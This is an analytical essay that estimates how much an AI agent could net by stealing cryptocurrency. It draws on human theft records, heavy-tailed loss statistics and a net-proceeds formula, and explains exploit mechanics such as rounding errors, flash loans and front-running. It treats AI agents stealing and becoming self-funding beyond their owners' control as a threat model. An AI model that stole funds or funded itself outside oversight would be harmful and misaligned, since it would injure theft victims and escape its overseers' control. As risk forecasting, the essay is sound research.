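# What records of human cryptocurrency theft say about how much AI agents could earn by stealing

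## Why use records of human theft to estimate what an AI agent could earn?

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people hold and send without a bank. A public database, copied across many computers, records who owns it. Thieves have stolen a great deal of cryptocurrency, and because the database is public, investigators can often work out within hours how much was taken. On 29 October 2026, someone emptied wallets belonging to Binance, a large company that trades and stores cryptocurrency. By the next morning, Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, had put the loss at about $6.4 billion, the largest in cryptocurrency's history, and had attributed it to a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor (*The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit*, 2026).

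AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. They are becoming good at finding and exploiting security flaws, including the kinds that some cryptocurrency thieves have used. If an agent set out to steal, on a person's orders or for some other reason, how much money could it get, and how much of that could it keep?

How much an agent could earn by stealing affects whether it could become self-funding, meaning that it pays for its own computing with money it has obtained itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold at the point where expected revenue covers operating costs: running the model, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent past that point would keep running after its owner stopped paying, though whoever hosts it could still switch it off.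 The income discussed in the paper is mostly legal, such as freelance work, trading, and the roughly $200 one agent made in a week from about 2,000 blog posts. Theft is another possible source. Agents have little history of theft, so the natural starting point is the long record of what human thieves took and how much of it they managed to spend.

### Blockchains, keys and the places where money sits

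A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers keep identical copies of. Once those computers agree to add a transaction, nobody can erase or reverse it. Anyone can see each transaction's amount, sending address and receiving address. An address is a string of characters that doesn't include its owner's name.

Control of an address depends on a pair of keys. The address derives from the public key, and the holder of the private key, a long secret number, uses it to sign payments. A wallet is the software or device that keeps the private key. The network checks only that the signature is valid, so a thief with a copy of the key can make payments just as the owner can. A key compromise is a theft in which the attacker gains access to the private keys or to the system that signs payments with them.

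Exchanges, such as Binance, are companies that swap one cryptocurrency for another or for ordinary money. Many customers leave their coins with the exchange, which then holds the keys for all of them, so a single break-in can yield a lot. Marino and Juels (2025) note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that regulators concentrate on exchanges, requiring them to identify customers and stop suspicious transfers.

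A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves money. Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of trading, lending and similar services run by smart contracts instead of a company's staff. Developers normally can't change the code after they deploy it, and it pays out to anyone who meets its conditions, including conditions the developers never meant to set. In November 2025 an attacker withdrew more than $120 million of other people's money from Balancer, a DeFi trading service, by exploiting code that rounded certain amounts in the wrong direction. A theft like this, which requires only a flaw in a smart contract and no stolen key or deceived person, is called a code exploit.

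Stablecoins are tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The company that issues them can often freeze them, which prevents the holder, including a thief, from moving them. Writing on AI agents sometimes leaves this out. Marino and Juels write that accounts on a blockchain can never be frozen, which is true for bitcoin and for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, but not for the large stablecoins. In one case reported by Chainalysis, funds began leaving Binance around 4:20 p.m. New York time, and the freezes had started by 5:14.

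### Why cryptocurrency is the usual test case

Opening a cryptocurrency account takes only a pair of keys, which any computer can generate. An AI agent has no legal identity and would struggle to pass a bank's identity checks, so Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to rely on cryptocurrency wallets. Agents already use these wallets for ordinary payments. By early 2026 they had made more than 140 million payments in one stablecoin, worth $43 million in total or about 31 cents each, according to *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (2026), a study of automated trading between blockchains.

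A thief can also turn a flaw in a smart contract into money in one step. Someone who steals a hospital's records still has to find a buyer or extort the hospital, and the proceeds depend on what the buyer or hospital will pay. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme of the AI company Anthropic, chose smart contracts for this reason. To value a flaw in ordinary software, researchers have to guess how many people use the software and what repairs will cost. With a smart contract, they can copy the blockchain, run the attack on the copy and count the stolen tokens.

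The third advantage of using cryptocurrency theft is that its records are public. A company that pays a ransom may keep quiet about it, but a transfer of stolen coins stays on the blockchain for anyone to study. Investigators still have to work out which transfers were thefts and who controls the receiving addresses, and they surely miss many small cases. An agent might also earn more from other crimes, and an estimate based on these records leaves out ransom, bank fraud and the sale of stolen data.

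### The outside view and the trouble with it

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information forecasters can use. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how well other novels sold. People rely heavily on singular information even when they have little of it. Kahneman and Tversky advised treating the case as one of many and starting from the distribution of past outcomes, which is now called the outside view. The set of past cases is the reference class.

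Kahneman later illustrated the point in McKinsey Quarterly with a textbook he had been writing with colleagues. He asked one of them, Seymour, how similar teams had done. Seymour estimated that 40 percent had failed and that the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. These rough figures gave a baseline, which is the prediction one would make about a project knowing only its category.

Forecasts about AI thieves can easily go wrong by starting with the agent's abilities (it reads code quickly, never sleeps and can run in a thousand copies) and multiplying up from there. The agent must also find a flaw worth using, reach the money before anyone else does, move it before a freeze and exchange it for something it can spend. Kahneman and Tversky described the same error in construction schedules, where each possible delay is unlikely but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and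 people are bad at judging that combined chance by intuition. A record of completed thefts already includes such failures, or at least those that came after the money left the victim.

The hard part is choosing the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky saw this in their own example, where a forecaster could compare a new book with others by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A broad class supplies plenty of data but mixes unlike things. Narrowing it makes the comparison closer, but the new case may then fall outside anything the class contains.

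A single event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which class one picks. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many regard it as a defect only of frequentism, which defines a probability as the share of cases in which something happens. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek argues that rival theories face versions of it as well, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. If he is right, forecasters have to decide which similarities matter and defend that choice, whichever definition of probability they use.

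For a stealing AI agent there are at least three candidate classes, and they differ enormously in scale.

Organised teams, above all North Korean ones, carry out state-run heists against exchanges and other large holders. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reported in *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026) that, according to Chainalysis figures, suspected North Korean attacks in 2026 caused an average loss of about $186 million each. It cautioned that it was unclear from the reports whether the count included Binance, which would raise the average considerably. These teams have resources that a lone program lacks. For example, North Korea places its own IT workers inside cryptocurrency companies to gain access, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025).

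Small thefts from personal wallets are at the other end. The Block reports Chainalysis figures of 158,000 incidents in 2025, with at least 80,000 victims and $713 million in losses, or roughly $4,500 per incident. Some of these thefts happen through deceptive links, which an agent could presumably send in bulk. But the category also includes thefts an agent could not carry out, such as "wrench attacks", in which criminals physically assault or kidnap the owner (Fortune, 2025).

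Code exploits look like the closest match to what an agent can do, since the thief needs only a computer and an understanding of the code. The amounts stolen vary widely. Balancer lost more than $120 million, while another attacker in 2025 got about $1,000 from a small contract that mishandled its fees. *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (Chainalysis, 2026) describes hackers who used a software bug to exchange worthless tokens for $320 million in bitcoin. The bug was in a payment network's software, so whether to count the case with smart contract flaws is a matter of judgement. That choice matters because a single case of that size can change the average for a whole year.

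The average state-run heist is about 41,000 times as large as the average theft from a personal wallet, so no forecast can sensibly use a value midway between the two.

Kahneman and Tversky suggest a partial solution, which is to predict a different quantity. The costs of two development projects in different industries may be impossible to compare, but the percentages by which they went over budget can be compared quite well. Similarly, the amount stolen in a North Korean heist is a poor guide to what an agent could take from a small contract, but the share of the money that thieves lose before they can spend it may be a better guide to what an agent would lose. It therefore helps to break the estimate into parts and find the best reference class for each.

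### A formula for net proceeds

Two sums need separate names. Gross takings are the market value of what left the victim's control, at prices on the day of the theft. Net proceeds are what the thief can spend after freezes, poor exchange prices, fees, price falls and the costs of the attack. The formula is:

Net proceeds = n × p × V × k × s − n × a

| Letter | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
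| n | number of targets tried | 1,000 |
| p | chance of success against each target | 1 in 100 |
| V | value within reach when an attack succeeds | $20,000 |
| k | share of that value not lost to rival attackers | 0.5 |
| s | survival rate: the part of gross takings that the thief can finally spend, before the costs of the attack | 0.6 |
| a | cost per attempt | $10 |

With these numbers, the agent breaks into ten targets holding $200,000 that it could steal. Rivals take half, so its gross takings are $100,000. Freezes, fees and bad prices remove 40 percent, leaving $60,000. The thousand attempts cost $10,000, so net proceeds are $50,000.

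Dividing everything by n shows that the campaign makes a profit when p × V × k × s exceeds a. In the example, the agent expects $60 from each attempt and spends $10 on it. If it succeeded only once in a thousand tries, it would expect $6 per attempt, and the whole campaign would lose $4,000. More attempts increase a profit or a loss but can't turn one into the other. The number of attempts is also limited because worthwhile targets run out. Xiao and colleagues began with more than 9.4 million contracts that developers had put on one blockchain in six months. They kept only recently traded tokens with published code and at least $1,000 in trading pools, which left 2,849.

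It is easy to overlook k, but an agent that finds a flaw may not be the one that gets the money. On many blockchains a transaction is visible while it waits for processing, so a rival program can copy a profitable one and pay a higher fee to go first, which traders call front-running. Agents may be especially exposed to this because, according to *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, their behaviour is regular and rivals can learn to predict it. Others may also find the same flaw independently, and the agent loses the money whether they steal it or rescue it. When Xiao and colleagues' agents discovered two new flaws, working on a copy of the blockchain, a well-meaning hacker rescued the money behind one of them, and a thief used the other four days after the discovery.

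The survival rate can fall to zero. In September 2025 a monitoring firm noticed suspicious activity around Venus, a DeFi lending service, 18 hours before an attack. Venus paused operations, recovered the funds within hours and then froze $3 million that the attacker controlled. According to The Block, the attacker ended up losing money.

V is the most problematic term, because an average can be far from the size of almost every actual theft. Chainalysis found that the largest hack of 2025 was more than 1,000 times the size of the median one, as PYMNTS reported in *Crypto Thefts Reached $3.4 Billion in 2025*. This kind of distribution, in which a few very large cases make up most of the total, is called heavy-tailed. Suppose that 999 of the thousand targets in the example hold $1,000 each and one holds about $19 million. The average is still $20,000 and the formula still gives $50,000. But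 99 times out of 100, the agent misses the big target, steals from about ten small ones and loses about $7,000 overall. One time in 100, it gets the big target and makes a profit of more than $5 million.

Even that assumes the big target is no harder to break into than the small ones. If its owners have paid for careful audits and the agent has no chance against it, the expected result is the $7,000 loss. Large thefts probably also draw faster freezes and more investigators, so s may fall as V rises. Multiplying averages ignores these links, so an estimate based on the average haul will be too high if the richest targets are also the best defended.

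## How much has been stolen, and how is it spread across thefts?

Between the start of 2021 and 29 October 2026, thieves took $22.34 billion in reported cryptocurrency hacks, according to Chainalysis figures in 品傳媒. Chainalysis suspects North Korean attackers of taking $13.24 billion of that, or 59 percent. The remaining $9.1 billion comes to about $1.6 billion a year for all other thieves combined.

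Chainalysis publishes a yearly total of stolen cryptocurrency each winter and often revises it later. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reported the first figures for 2022 and 2023 in *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* and *Funds Stolen from 2023 Crypto Thefts Down More Than 50% from 2022* (2024). The first figure for 2024 is in Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). Later figures come from Reuters' *Losses from crypto hacks jump to $2.2 billion in 2024, report says*, from The Block, and from Asia Times, which republished Chainalysis's review of 2025 in full. The best source for 2026 is *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by TRM Labs, a competing tracing firm.

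| Year | Total as first published | Later figure | North Korean part | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | under $1 billion | | 7 percent | Chainalysis (total), TRM Labs (share) |
| 2021 | over $1 billion | | 15 percent | Chainalysis |
| 2022 | $3.8 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.7 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2023 | $1.7 billion | $1.8 billion | | Chainalysis |
| 2024 | $2.2 billion | $3.38 billion | $1.34 billion | Chainalysis |
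| 2025 | $3.41 billion | | $2.02 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2026, to 30 October | about $8.7 billion | | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

The entries for 2020 and 2021 are vague because they are based on a Reuters remark that 2024 was the fourth year in a row above $1 billion. The total for 2026 is calculated from two TRM figures, the $7.4 billion and North Korea's 85 percent share of all hack losses.

Thieves took nearly three quarters of the 2026 total from Binance in one evening. Until the autumn, the year's losses had looked small. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* reports a record number of hacks for the first six months but less than $1 billion in losses. In the same months of 2025, North Korea alone stole about $1.7 billion.

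Monthly totals vary even more. The security firm PeckShield counted $6.48 billion for October 2026 and $268.8 million for November, according to *Crypto Hacks in November 2026* (2026), a roundup by the software company iFynx. That is a fall of 96 percent. But without the Binance theft, October's total would be lower than November's, at somewhere between $80 million and $180 million, depending on which estimate of that theft one subtracts.

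### Why the counters disagree

TRM Labs counted $2.7 billion stolen in 2025, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* from CertiK, a firm that checks smart contracts for flaws, puts the year's total at $3.4 billion (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation). Chainalysis puts it at $3.41 billion, and *Laundering Race 2025*, from Global Ledger, another tracing firm, at $4.04 billion.

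These firms all use roughly the same method. Investigators learn of a theft from the victim or from odd transfers on the blockchain, identify the addresses that received the money, and add up the dollar value of what arrived. The firms differ mainly in which thefts they include. Chainalysis's $3.41 billion includes $713 million stolen from personal wallets. Without that, its total is $2.7 billion, the same as TRM's, so the two firms may barely disagree about how much was stolen from hacked companies.

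Some cases barely count as cryptocurrency theft. About half of PeckShield's total for November 2026 comes from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a French bank, where attackers made fraudulent transfers from the bank's own account and then converted the money into cryptocurrency. Other large losses involve no hacker. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) studies 601 technical exploits worth $9.6 billion and excludes ten collapses worth $61.8 billion, including that of the exchange FTX. Including the collapses would make the total more than seven times as large.

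The total stolen also depends on the date used to price the coins. Chainalysis values coins at the time of the theft, so its totals measure gross takings. The Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost 4,502.9 bitcoin in 2024, worth $305 million at the time. By December, with bitcoin above $100,000, the same coins were worth more than $450 million. Over a longer period, the choice of date matters even more. *What's the expected loss when Bitcoin is under cyberattack?* (Grobys, Dufitinema and colleagues, 2022) puts bitcoin thefts from 2011 to 2021 at about 1.7 million coins and more than $700 million, or roughly $410 a coin. At $100,000 a coin, those coins would be worth $170 billion, more than seven times Chainalysis's total for all hacks since 2021.

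Differences caused by later revisions are the hardest to interpret. Chainalysis warns that its totals are lower bounds because it keeps finding more criminal addresses. It raised its estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, but its estimate of 2023 thefts rose only from $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion. The theft estimate probably changed less because hacked companies usually notice and disclose the theft, while scammers' addresses may take years to find.

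The exception is 2024, for which Chainalysis raised its theft total by more than half, from $2.2 billion to $3.38 billion. The earlier figure covered thefts from cryptocurrency platforms, while 44 percent of the later one, or about $1.5 billion, came from personal wallets. The amount attributed to North Korea stayed at $1.34 billion. The revision therefore seems to reflect a wider scope, and probably not the discovery of overlooked hacks. Most of the apparent increase in theft between the first 2024 figure and the 2025 figure is not real.

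North Korea's share also depends on which total is used. In 2025, North Korea took 59 percent of everything stolen but 76 percent of what was stolen from companies and other services. Its share for 2024 was 61 percent of the total first published, but is 40 percent of the revised total.

### How sure is the North Korean count?

In late September 2026, thieves stole €332.8 million from Bitget, another exchange. Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) named North Korea only as a suspect. A month later, TRM listed Bitget among North Korea's five largest thefts, with Binance, Bybit, DMM Bitcoin and Ronin, a service for moving tokens between blockchains.

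According to 品傳媒, Chainalysis grew more confident that North Korea was behind the next case, the Binance theft, because the thieves had mixed the money with funds from the Bitget theft. The mixing is good evidence that the same people handled both sums, though two groups who hired the same launderer might leave a similar trace. The two attributions are therefore not independent, and the two thefts together account for about half of all the money that TRM attributes to North Korea.

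Counts of North Korean thefts differ far more than estimates of the amount stolen. TRM counts 100 since 2017. Chainalysis counted 47 in 2024 alone, according to The Record, and CertiK counted 79 in 2025. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* credits Taylor Monahan, an independent researcher, with listing 263 between 2016 and early 2026. It says mainstream counts leave out hundreds of smaller thefts from individuals, company founders and minor projects. Even Monahan's list is probably incomplete, since CertiK says other small attacks have likely gone unreported.

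By TRM's figures, North Korea had stolen about $5.4 billion in at most 96 thefts by the end of 2025 (at least four of the hundred happened in 2026). CertiK gives $6.75 billion for the 263 thefts on Monahan's list. The longer list adds about 170 thefts but only $1.35 billion, or around $8 million per extra theft, and lowers the average from at least $56 million to $26 million. This comparison is rough, because CertiK may have combined Monahan's count with Chainalysis's total. Chainalysis published the same $6.75 billion as its lower bound for North Korea.

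Leaving a hundred small thefts out of a count barely changes the total but raises the average a great deal. This happens in academic datasets too. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) covers 218 incidents and $7.76 billion, an average of $36 million. Elem and Talmon's 601 exploits average $16 million. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) covers 1,075 DeFi loss events worth $9.45 billion, an average of $8.8 million. The three datasets cover different years and kinds of victim, but their totals are within about a quarter of one another, while their averages differ by up to a factor of four.

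Compiling such a list takes a lot of judgement. Bundi, for example, merged seven public databases with more than 8,600 records in total. Many records were duplicates, sometimes under different names, so he treated two entries as the same theft if their dates were within a week of each other and their losses within 10 percent. He removed exchange hacks, scams on individuals and other cases outside DeFi. When the databases gave different losses for the same event, he used the middle value. Only half of his final events appear in more than one database.

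### A few thefts hold most of the money

The 100 North Korean thefts in TRM's data add up to $12.8 billion, an average of $128 million. Five of them account for $9.1 billion. The table below shows the effect of removing the largest thefts step by step.

| TRM's North Korean thefts | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | $12.8 billion | $128 million |
| Without Binance | 99 | $6.4 billion | $65 million |
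| Without the five largest | 95 | $3.7 billion | $39 million |
| Also without KelpDAO and Drift | 93 | $3.1 billion | $34 million |

KelpDAO and Drift, two DeFi services, lost $292 million and $285 million in April 2026. The second row is also roughly what TRM would have calculated on the morning of 29 October. By the next day, a single theft had doubled the average across almost ten years of records.

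The Binance theft probably also inflates Chainalysis's $186 million average for suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. Chainalysis's total for North Korean thefts rose from $6.75 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.24 billion on 29 October 2026, so at least $6.5 billion was stolen in 2026. TRM counts only about $1 billion from North Korea's thefts that year other than Binance, so Chainalysis's total must include Binance, and its average presumably does too. If so, the average implies between 35 and 40 attacks, and those other than Binance averaged less than $30 million.

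Losses in 2025 were similarly concentrated. Fortune reported that three hacks accounted for more than two thirds of the stolen money, but the exact figure in Chainalysis's review, 69 percent, covers only losses by services. When thefts from personal wallets are included, the three hacks account for about 55 percent of the total. Most of that came from Bybit, an exchange that lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025.

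A few thefts account for most of the money in quieter periods too. From January to April 2026, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*, the Drift and KelpDAO thefts made up 3 percent of incidents and 76 percent of the money stolen. The other 65 or so thefts averaged a little under $3 million. The 64 hacks PeckShield counted in November 2026 averaged $4.2 million, or $1.2 million without the three largest.

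The gap between the typical hack and the largest ones may be widening. Immunefi, which pays rewards to people who report flaws, found that the typical hack takes less than it did in earlier years, while the largest ones have grown. Its paper *What an Onchain Hack Actually Costs* covers 191 hacks in 2024 and 2025. Exchanges suffered only 20 of them but lost $2.55 billion, an average of $128 million per hack. The other 171 averaged about $12 million.

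### Thefts from personal wallets

Most victims of cryptocurrency theft are individuals, but Bybit's attackers stole twice as much in one theft as was taken in all 158,000 personal-wallet thefts of 2025 combined. Those personal-wallet thefts averaged about $4,500 each, and a thief would need about 1.4 million thefts of that size to match what left Binance.

The number of these thefts has nearly tripled since 2022, when Chainalysis counted 54,000, and the number of victims has risen from 40,000 to at least 80,000. But the amount stolen fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025, from $1.5 billion to $713 million. Chainalysis concluded that thieves were reaching more people and taking less from each. It attributed the increase in thefts mainly to the wider use of cryptocurrency. Solana, a blockchain with many active personal wallets, had about 26,500 victims, more than any other. But theft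 was more common per wallet on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains.

Chainalysis regards all these figures as lower bounds and believes the true number of cases is far higher. Someone who loses $300 to a deceptive link may never report it, and the transfer can look like an ordinary payment. If the missing cases are mostly small, the real average is below $4,500.

The average theft is much smaller when wallet thefts are included. CertiK's 656 incidents in 2025 average $5.2 million. Dividing Chainalysis's total of $3.41 billion by those 656 incidents plus the 158,000 wallet thefts gives an average of about $21,500. Hardly any theft is close to either average. Most hacks of companies take far less than $5.2 million, and $21,500 is almost five times the average wallet theft.

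### What a power law does to an average

Statisticians often describe heavy-tailed data with a power law. In a power law, the chance that a theft is larger than some amount x falls in proportion to x raised to a fixed power. For thefts above a minimum size m:

Chance that a theft exceeds x = (m / x)^α

The tail exponent α measures how quickly thefts become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, thefts above $100 million are one tenth as common as thefts above $10 million. They are also about ten times as large, so thefts between $10 million and $100 million bring in as much money in total as thefts between $1 million and $10 million. The same is true of every tenfold range.

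| Tail exponent α | A tenfold larger theft is rarer by a factor of | Money in each tenfold band, compared with the band below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | one tenth |
| 1.33 | 21 | about half |
| 1 | 10 | the same |
| 0.7 | 5 | double |

When α is above 1, each band adds less than the one before, and the bands sum to a finite average. When α is 1 or below, each band adds at least as much as the one before, and the average is infinite. The amount stolen is always finite, so in practice an infinite average means that the average of past cases keeps climbing as the record gets longer, because eventually a case arrives that outweighs the earlier ones.

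Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost in a data breach. They calculated that, with this exponent, total losses grow in proportion to time raised to the power 1/0.7. Over twice as many years, the total would be about 2.7 times as large, even if breaches were no more frequent.

For cryptocurrency, Elem and Talmon fitted a power law to their 601 exploits and got an exponent of about 1.33. Some authors use α for the exponent of the tail, as in the formula above, and others for that of the density curve, which is larger by 1. The losses fit the tail reading much better. Elem and Talmon found that fewer than 50 exploits, about 8 percent, account for some 80 percent of the total. A pure power law with a tail exponent of 1.33 would put 54 percent of the money in the top 8 percent. If 1.33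 were the density exponent, the tail exponent would be only 0.33, and a single theft would probably hold most of the money. Real losses are still more concentrated than the tail reading predicts, since a pure power law would need a tail exponent near 1.1 to put 80 percent of the money in the top 8 percent.

Another reason for caution is that Elem and Talmon take the result of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (p < 0.001) as confirmation of the fitted curve. The test measures the largest gap between the data and the curve, and in its usual form, a p-value that small is evidence against the curve.

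Bundi fitted the tail separately for seven kinds of DeFi service, using a related distribution whose parameter is the inverse of the tail exponent. His results correspond to exponents between about 1.3 and 1.6 for lending services, stablecoins, exchanges and yield products, which invest customers' tokens for them. For bridges, services like Ronin that move tokens between blockchains, the exponent is 0.53, well inside the range where the average is infinite. To get sensible results for bridges, Bundi had to assume that no theft could exceed the holdings of the largest single service. Without that limit, his estimate of a once-in-a-thousand-years loss was 673 times all the money in bridges.

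These estimates are uncertain because each is based on 20 to 51 large thefts. For bridges, the 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent is 0.3 to 1.7, so the average could be finite or infinite. Removing the largest theft from the lending data raises the lending exponent from 1.3 to 2.9. Bundi also compared his curve with a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the amount by ten. A lognormal distribution always has a finite average. The two curves fitted about equally well in all seven cases.

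So nobody can yet tell whether the average amount stolen per cryptocurrency theft has a stable long-run value. Even if it does, measuring it would take a very long record. Halving the typical error of an average normally takes four times as many observations. With a tail exponent of 1.33, it takes about 16 times as many, and with an exponent of 1.1, about 2,000 times as many.

### Why a single thief should look at the median

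In Bundi's data, the median DeFi theft was $500,000, meaning half were larger and half smaller, while the average was $8.79 million. The largest, from Ronin in 2022, was $624 million. For thefts from bridges, the median was $2.9 million and the average was $53 million. Chainalysis reports that the largest hack of 2025 was more than 1,000 times the median, which puts that year's median below about $1.5 million.

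*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* concludes that people who defend cryptocurrency services should plan for the rare, very large thefts. An insurer of all DeFi services would also care about the average, because it would pay for every theft, including these. But a thief who succeeds once gets the proceeds of only one theft. If DeFi thefts followed a lognormal curve with Bundi's median and average, about 88 percent of them would bring in less than the average.

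The average is also a poor guide to the total from several thefts. On the same curve, ten random thefts have an expected total of $88 million. But in half of such runs, the largest theft is below $18 million, and the total usually depends mostly on that one theft. Multiplying the median by ten gives $5 million, which is too low because any of the ten thefts could be a big one. The best way to estimate the total for a thief with several successes is to draw many random sets of past thefts, add up each set and take the median of the sums.

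Medians can mislead too, because they depend on how many small thefts were counted. If Bundi's databases missed several hundred thefts of a few thousand dollars each, the true median would be well below $500,000, while the average would fall less sharply. A median is therefore useful only when reported with the minimum size and the kind of theft it covers.

Chainalysis found that between 2022 and 2025 North Korean hacks clustered at the top of the size range, while other thieves' hacks were spread across all sizes. In 2024, North Korea's 47 thefts averaged $29 million, and the other 256 that Chainalysis counted averaged about $3.4 million. In CertiK's data for 2025, 79 North Korean thefts averaged $26 million, and the other 577 averaged $2.3 million. For a forecaster who doesn't expect an AI agent to match a state's hacking teams, the thefts not attributed to North Korea are a better starting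 point, though their median is probably lower than their average.

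## How much of the money was taken through flaws in code alone?

In most recent years, thieves took less than half of the stolen money by exploiting flaws in code, the kind of theft closest to what an AI agent could do alone. They took more by obtaining private keys, breaking into the systems that sign payments, or deceiving the people who approve payments.

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* sorts its 218 thefts by cause. Four causes lie outside a contract's code: stolen keys, deception, tampering with software the victim relied on, and abuse of a project's voting rules. The other thefts are mostly code exploits. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's yearly figures.

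| Period | Total stolen | Share from the four outside causes | Remainder, mostly code exploits | Average theft in the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.91 billion | 17 percent | $2.4 billion | $69 million |
| 2023 | $1.28 billion | 66 percent | $440 million | $13 million |
| 2024 | $1.08 billion | 75 percent | $275 million | $10 million |
| 2025 | $2.36 billion | 71 percent | $690 million | $17 million |
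| 2026, to 27 March | $0.13 billion | 25 percent | $100 million | $8 million |

On these figures, code exploits made up about 25 percent of losses in 2024, 29 percent in 2025 and 75 percent in early 2026.

The figure for 2022 is doubtful. The paper describes the $624 million Ronin theft as a case of stolen keys, but its total for all four outside causes that year is only $502 million, so it must count Ronin elsewhere. Including Ronin among the outside causes would raise their share from 17 to 39 percent and leave a remainder of $1.8 billion. The paper also classes a $181 million theft from a service called Beanstalk as abuse of voting rules, because the attacker borrowed enough votes to pass a proposal. That theft could instead count as a code exploit, since it required no stolen key or deceived person.

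A single theft can greatly change the share of losses that comes from code exploits. That share was 29 percent in 2025, but would have been about 75 percent without the Bybit theft. The dollar amount taken through code exploits is steadier, at between $275 million and $690 million in each full year since 2023. It is also more useful for judging what an agent could earn, because it is roughly the total taken by all code exploiters worldwide.

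The early figure for 2026 was out of date within weeks. TRM Labs attributes 85 percent of the year's hack losses up to 30 October to North Korea, and says most of North Korea's money comes from a few compromises of infrastructure, in which the attacker takes over the computers, accounts or approval procedures that control the money. TRM's examples are the five largest North Korean thefts, including Binance and Bybit. If North Korea stole all its 2026 money this way, code exploits made up at most 15 percent of the year's losses up to that date, or about $1.3 billion. The real figure is probably well below that, since other thieves steal keys too.

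November 2026 had no theft on the scale of Binance, and code exploits still brought in little. In *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (2026), Rivas reports that CertiK attributed $207.6 million of the month's $268.2 million in losses to eleven wallet breaches. Six thefts of private keys took another $22.1 million. CertiK classed 34 of the month's 63 incidents as exploits, but they brought in only $21.5 million, or 8 percent of the losses, an average of about $632,000 each.

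The figure for wallet breaches must include the $133 million taken from the French bank Arkéa, because no other category is that large. If we leave out that theft because it began in an ordinary bank account, the share taken through exploits doubles to 16 percent, while wallet breaches still account for 55 percent.

### How a rounding error becomes money

A small arithmetic mistake in Balancer's code allowed a theft of more than $120 million. Balancer's users trade against pools of tokens that other users have deposited. Smart contracts usually calculate in whole units, so they often have to round, and Balancer's code rounded in the wrong direction.

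Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool sells token B for 1.9 units of token A each. The contract rounds the cost of each purchase to a whole unit of A. A buyer wants 1,000 units of B, worth 1,900 units of A.

| How the buyer gets 1,000 units of B | Cost in A | Buyer's gain in A |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase of 1,000 | 1,900 | 0 |
| 1,000 purchases of one unit, rounded down | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1,000 purchases of one unit, rounded up | 2,000 | −100 |

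Rounding down lets a buyer who splits a purchase take 900 units from the people who funded the pool. Rounding up prevents this because splitting then costs the buyer money.

One unit of a token is often worth far less than a cent, so a gain of 900 units wouldn't cover the transaction fee. The attacker has to make the error large compared with the numbers in the calculation. An error of one unit hardly matters if a contract derives a price from a balance of a billion units. But if the attacker can first trade that balance down to ten units, the same error changes the price by about 10 percent, and anything else the contract sells at that price becomes too cheap.

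Attackers don't need much money of their own to exploit flaws in code, because they can use a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender risks nothing. An attacker can borrow millions, distort a price, collect the profit and repay the loan in that one transaction. A failed attempt costs little more than the transaction fee.

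The difficulty of an attack seems largely unrelated to how much it yields. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the revenue from past exploits and several measures of complexity, such as code complexity. Revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time.

### The largest DeFi thefts of 2026

Even within DeFi, the two largest thefts in the first half of 2026, from KelpDAO and Drift, were not code exploits. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) lists 135 incidents between 1 January and 29 June, with losses of $940 million. Those two thefts account for 61 percent of the losses.

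The table sorts these two and several smaller cases from 2026 by cause. The smaller ones are examples, not a ranking.

| Victim | Loss | How the attacker got the money | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| KelpDAO | $292 million | Compromised computers outside the blockchain, then forged a message between two blockchains | Infrastructure compromise |
| Drift | $285 million | Gained the powers of a wallet that needs several people's signatures, then changed the rules for loans | Key compromise |
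| Truebit | $26.4 million | Made a number in an old contract exceed its maximum, which upset the price calculation | Code exploit |
| Pots Money | $5.7 million | Used an account with special powers to create a billion tokens, then sold them | Unclear |
| sBOLD | $3.4 million | Bought shares in a fund whose contract undervalued them | Code exploit |
| Solv | $2.7 million | Made a contract issue tokens twice for one deposit | Code exploit |

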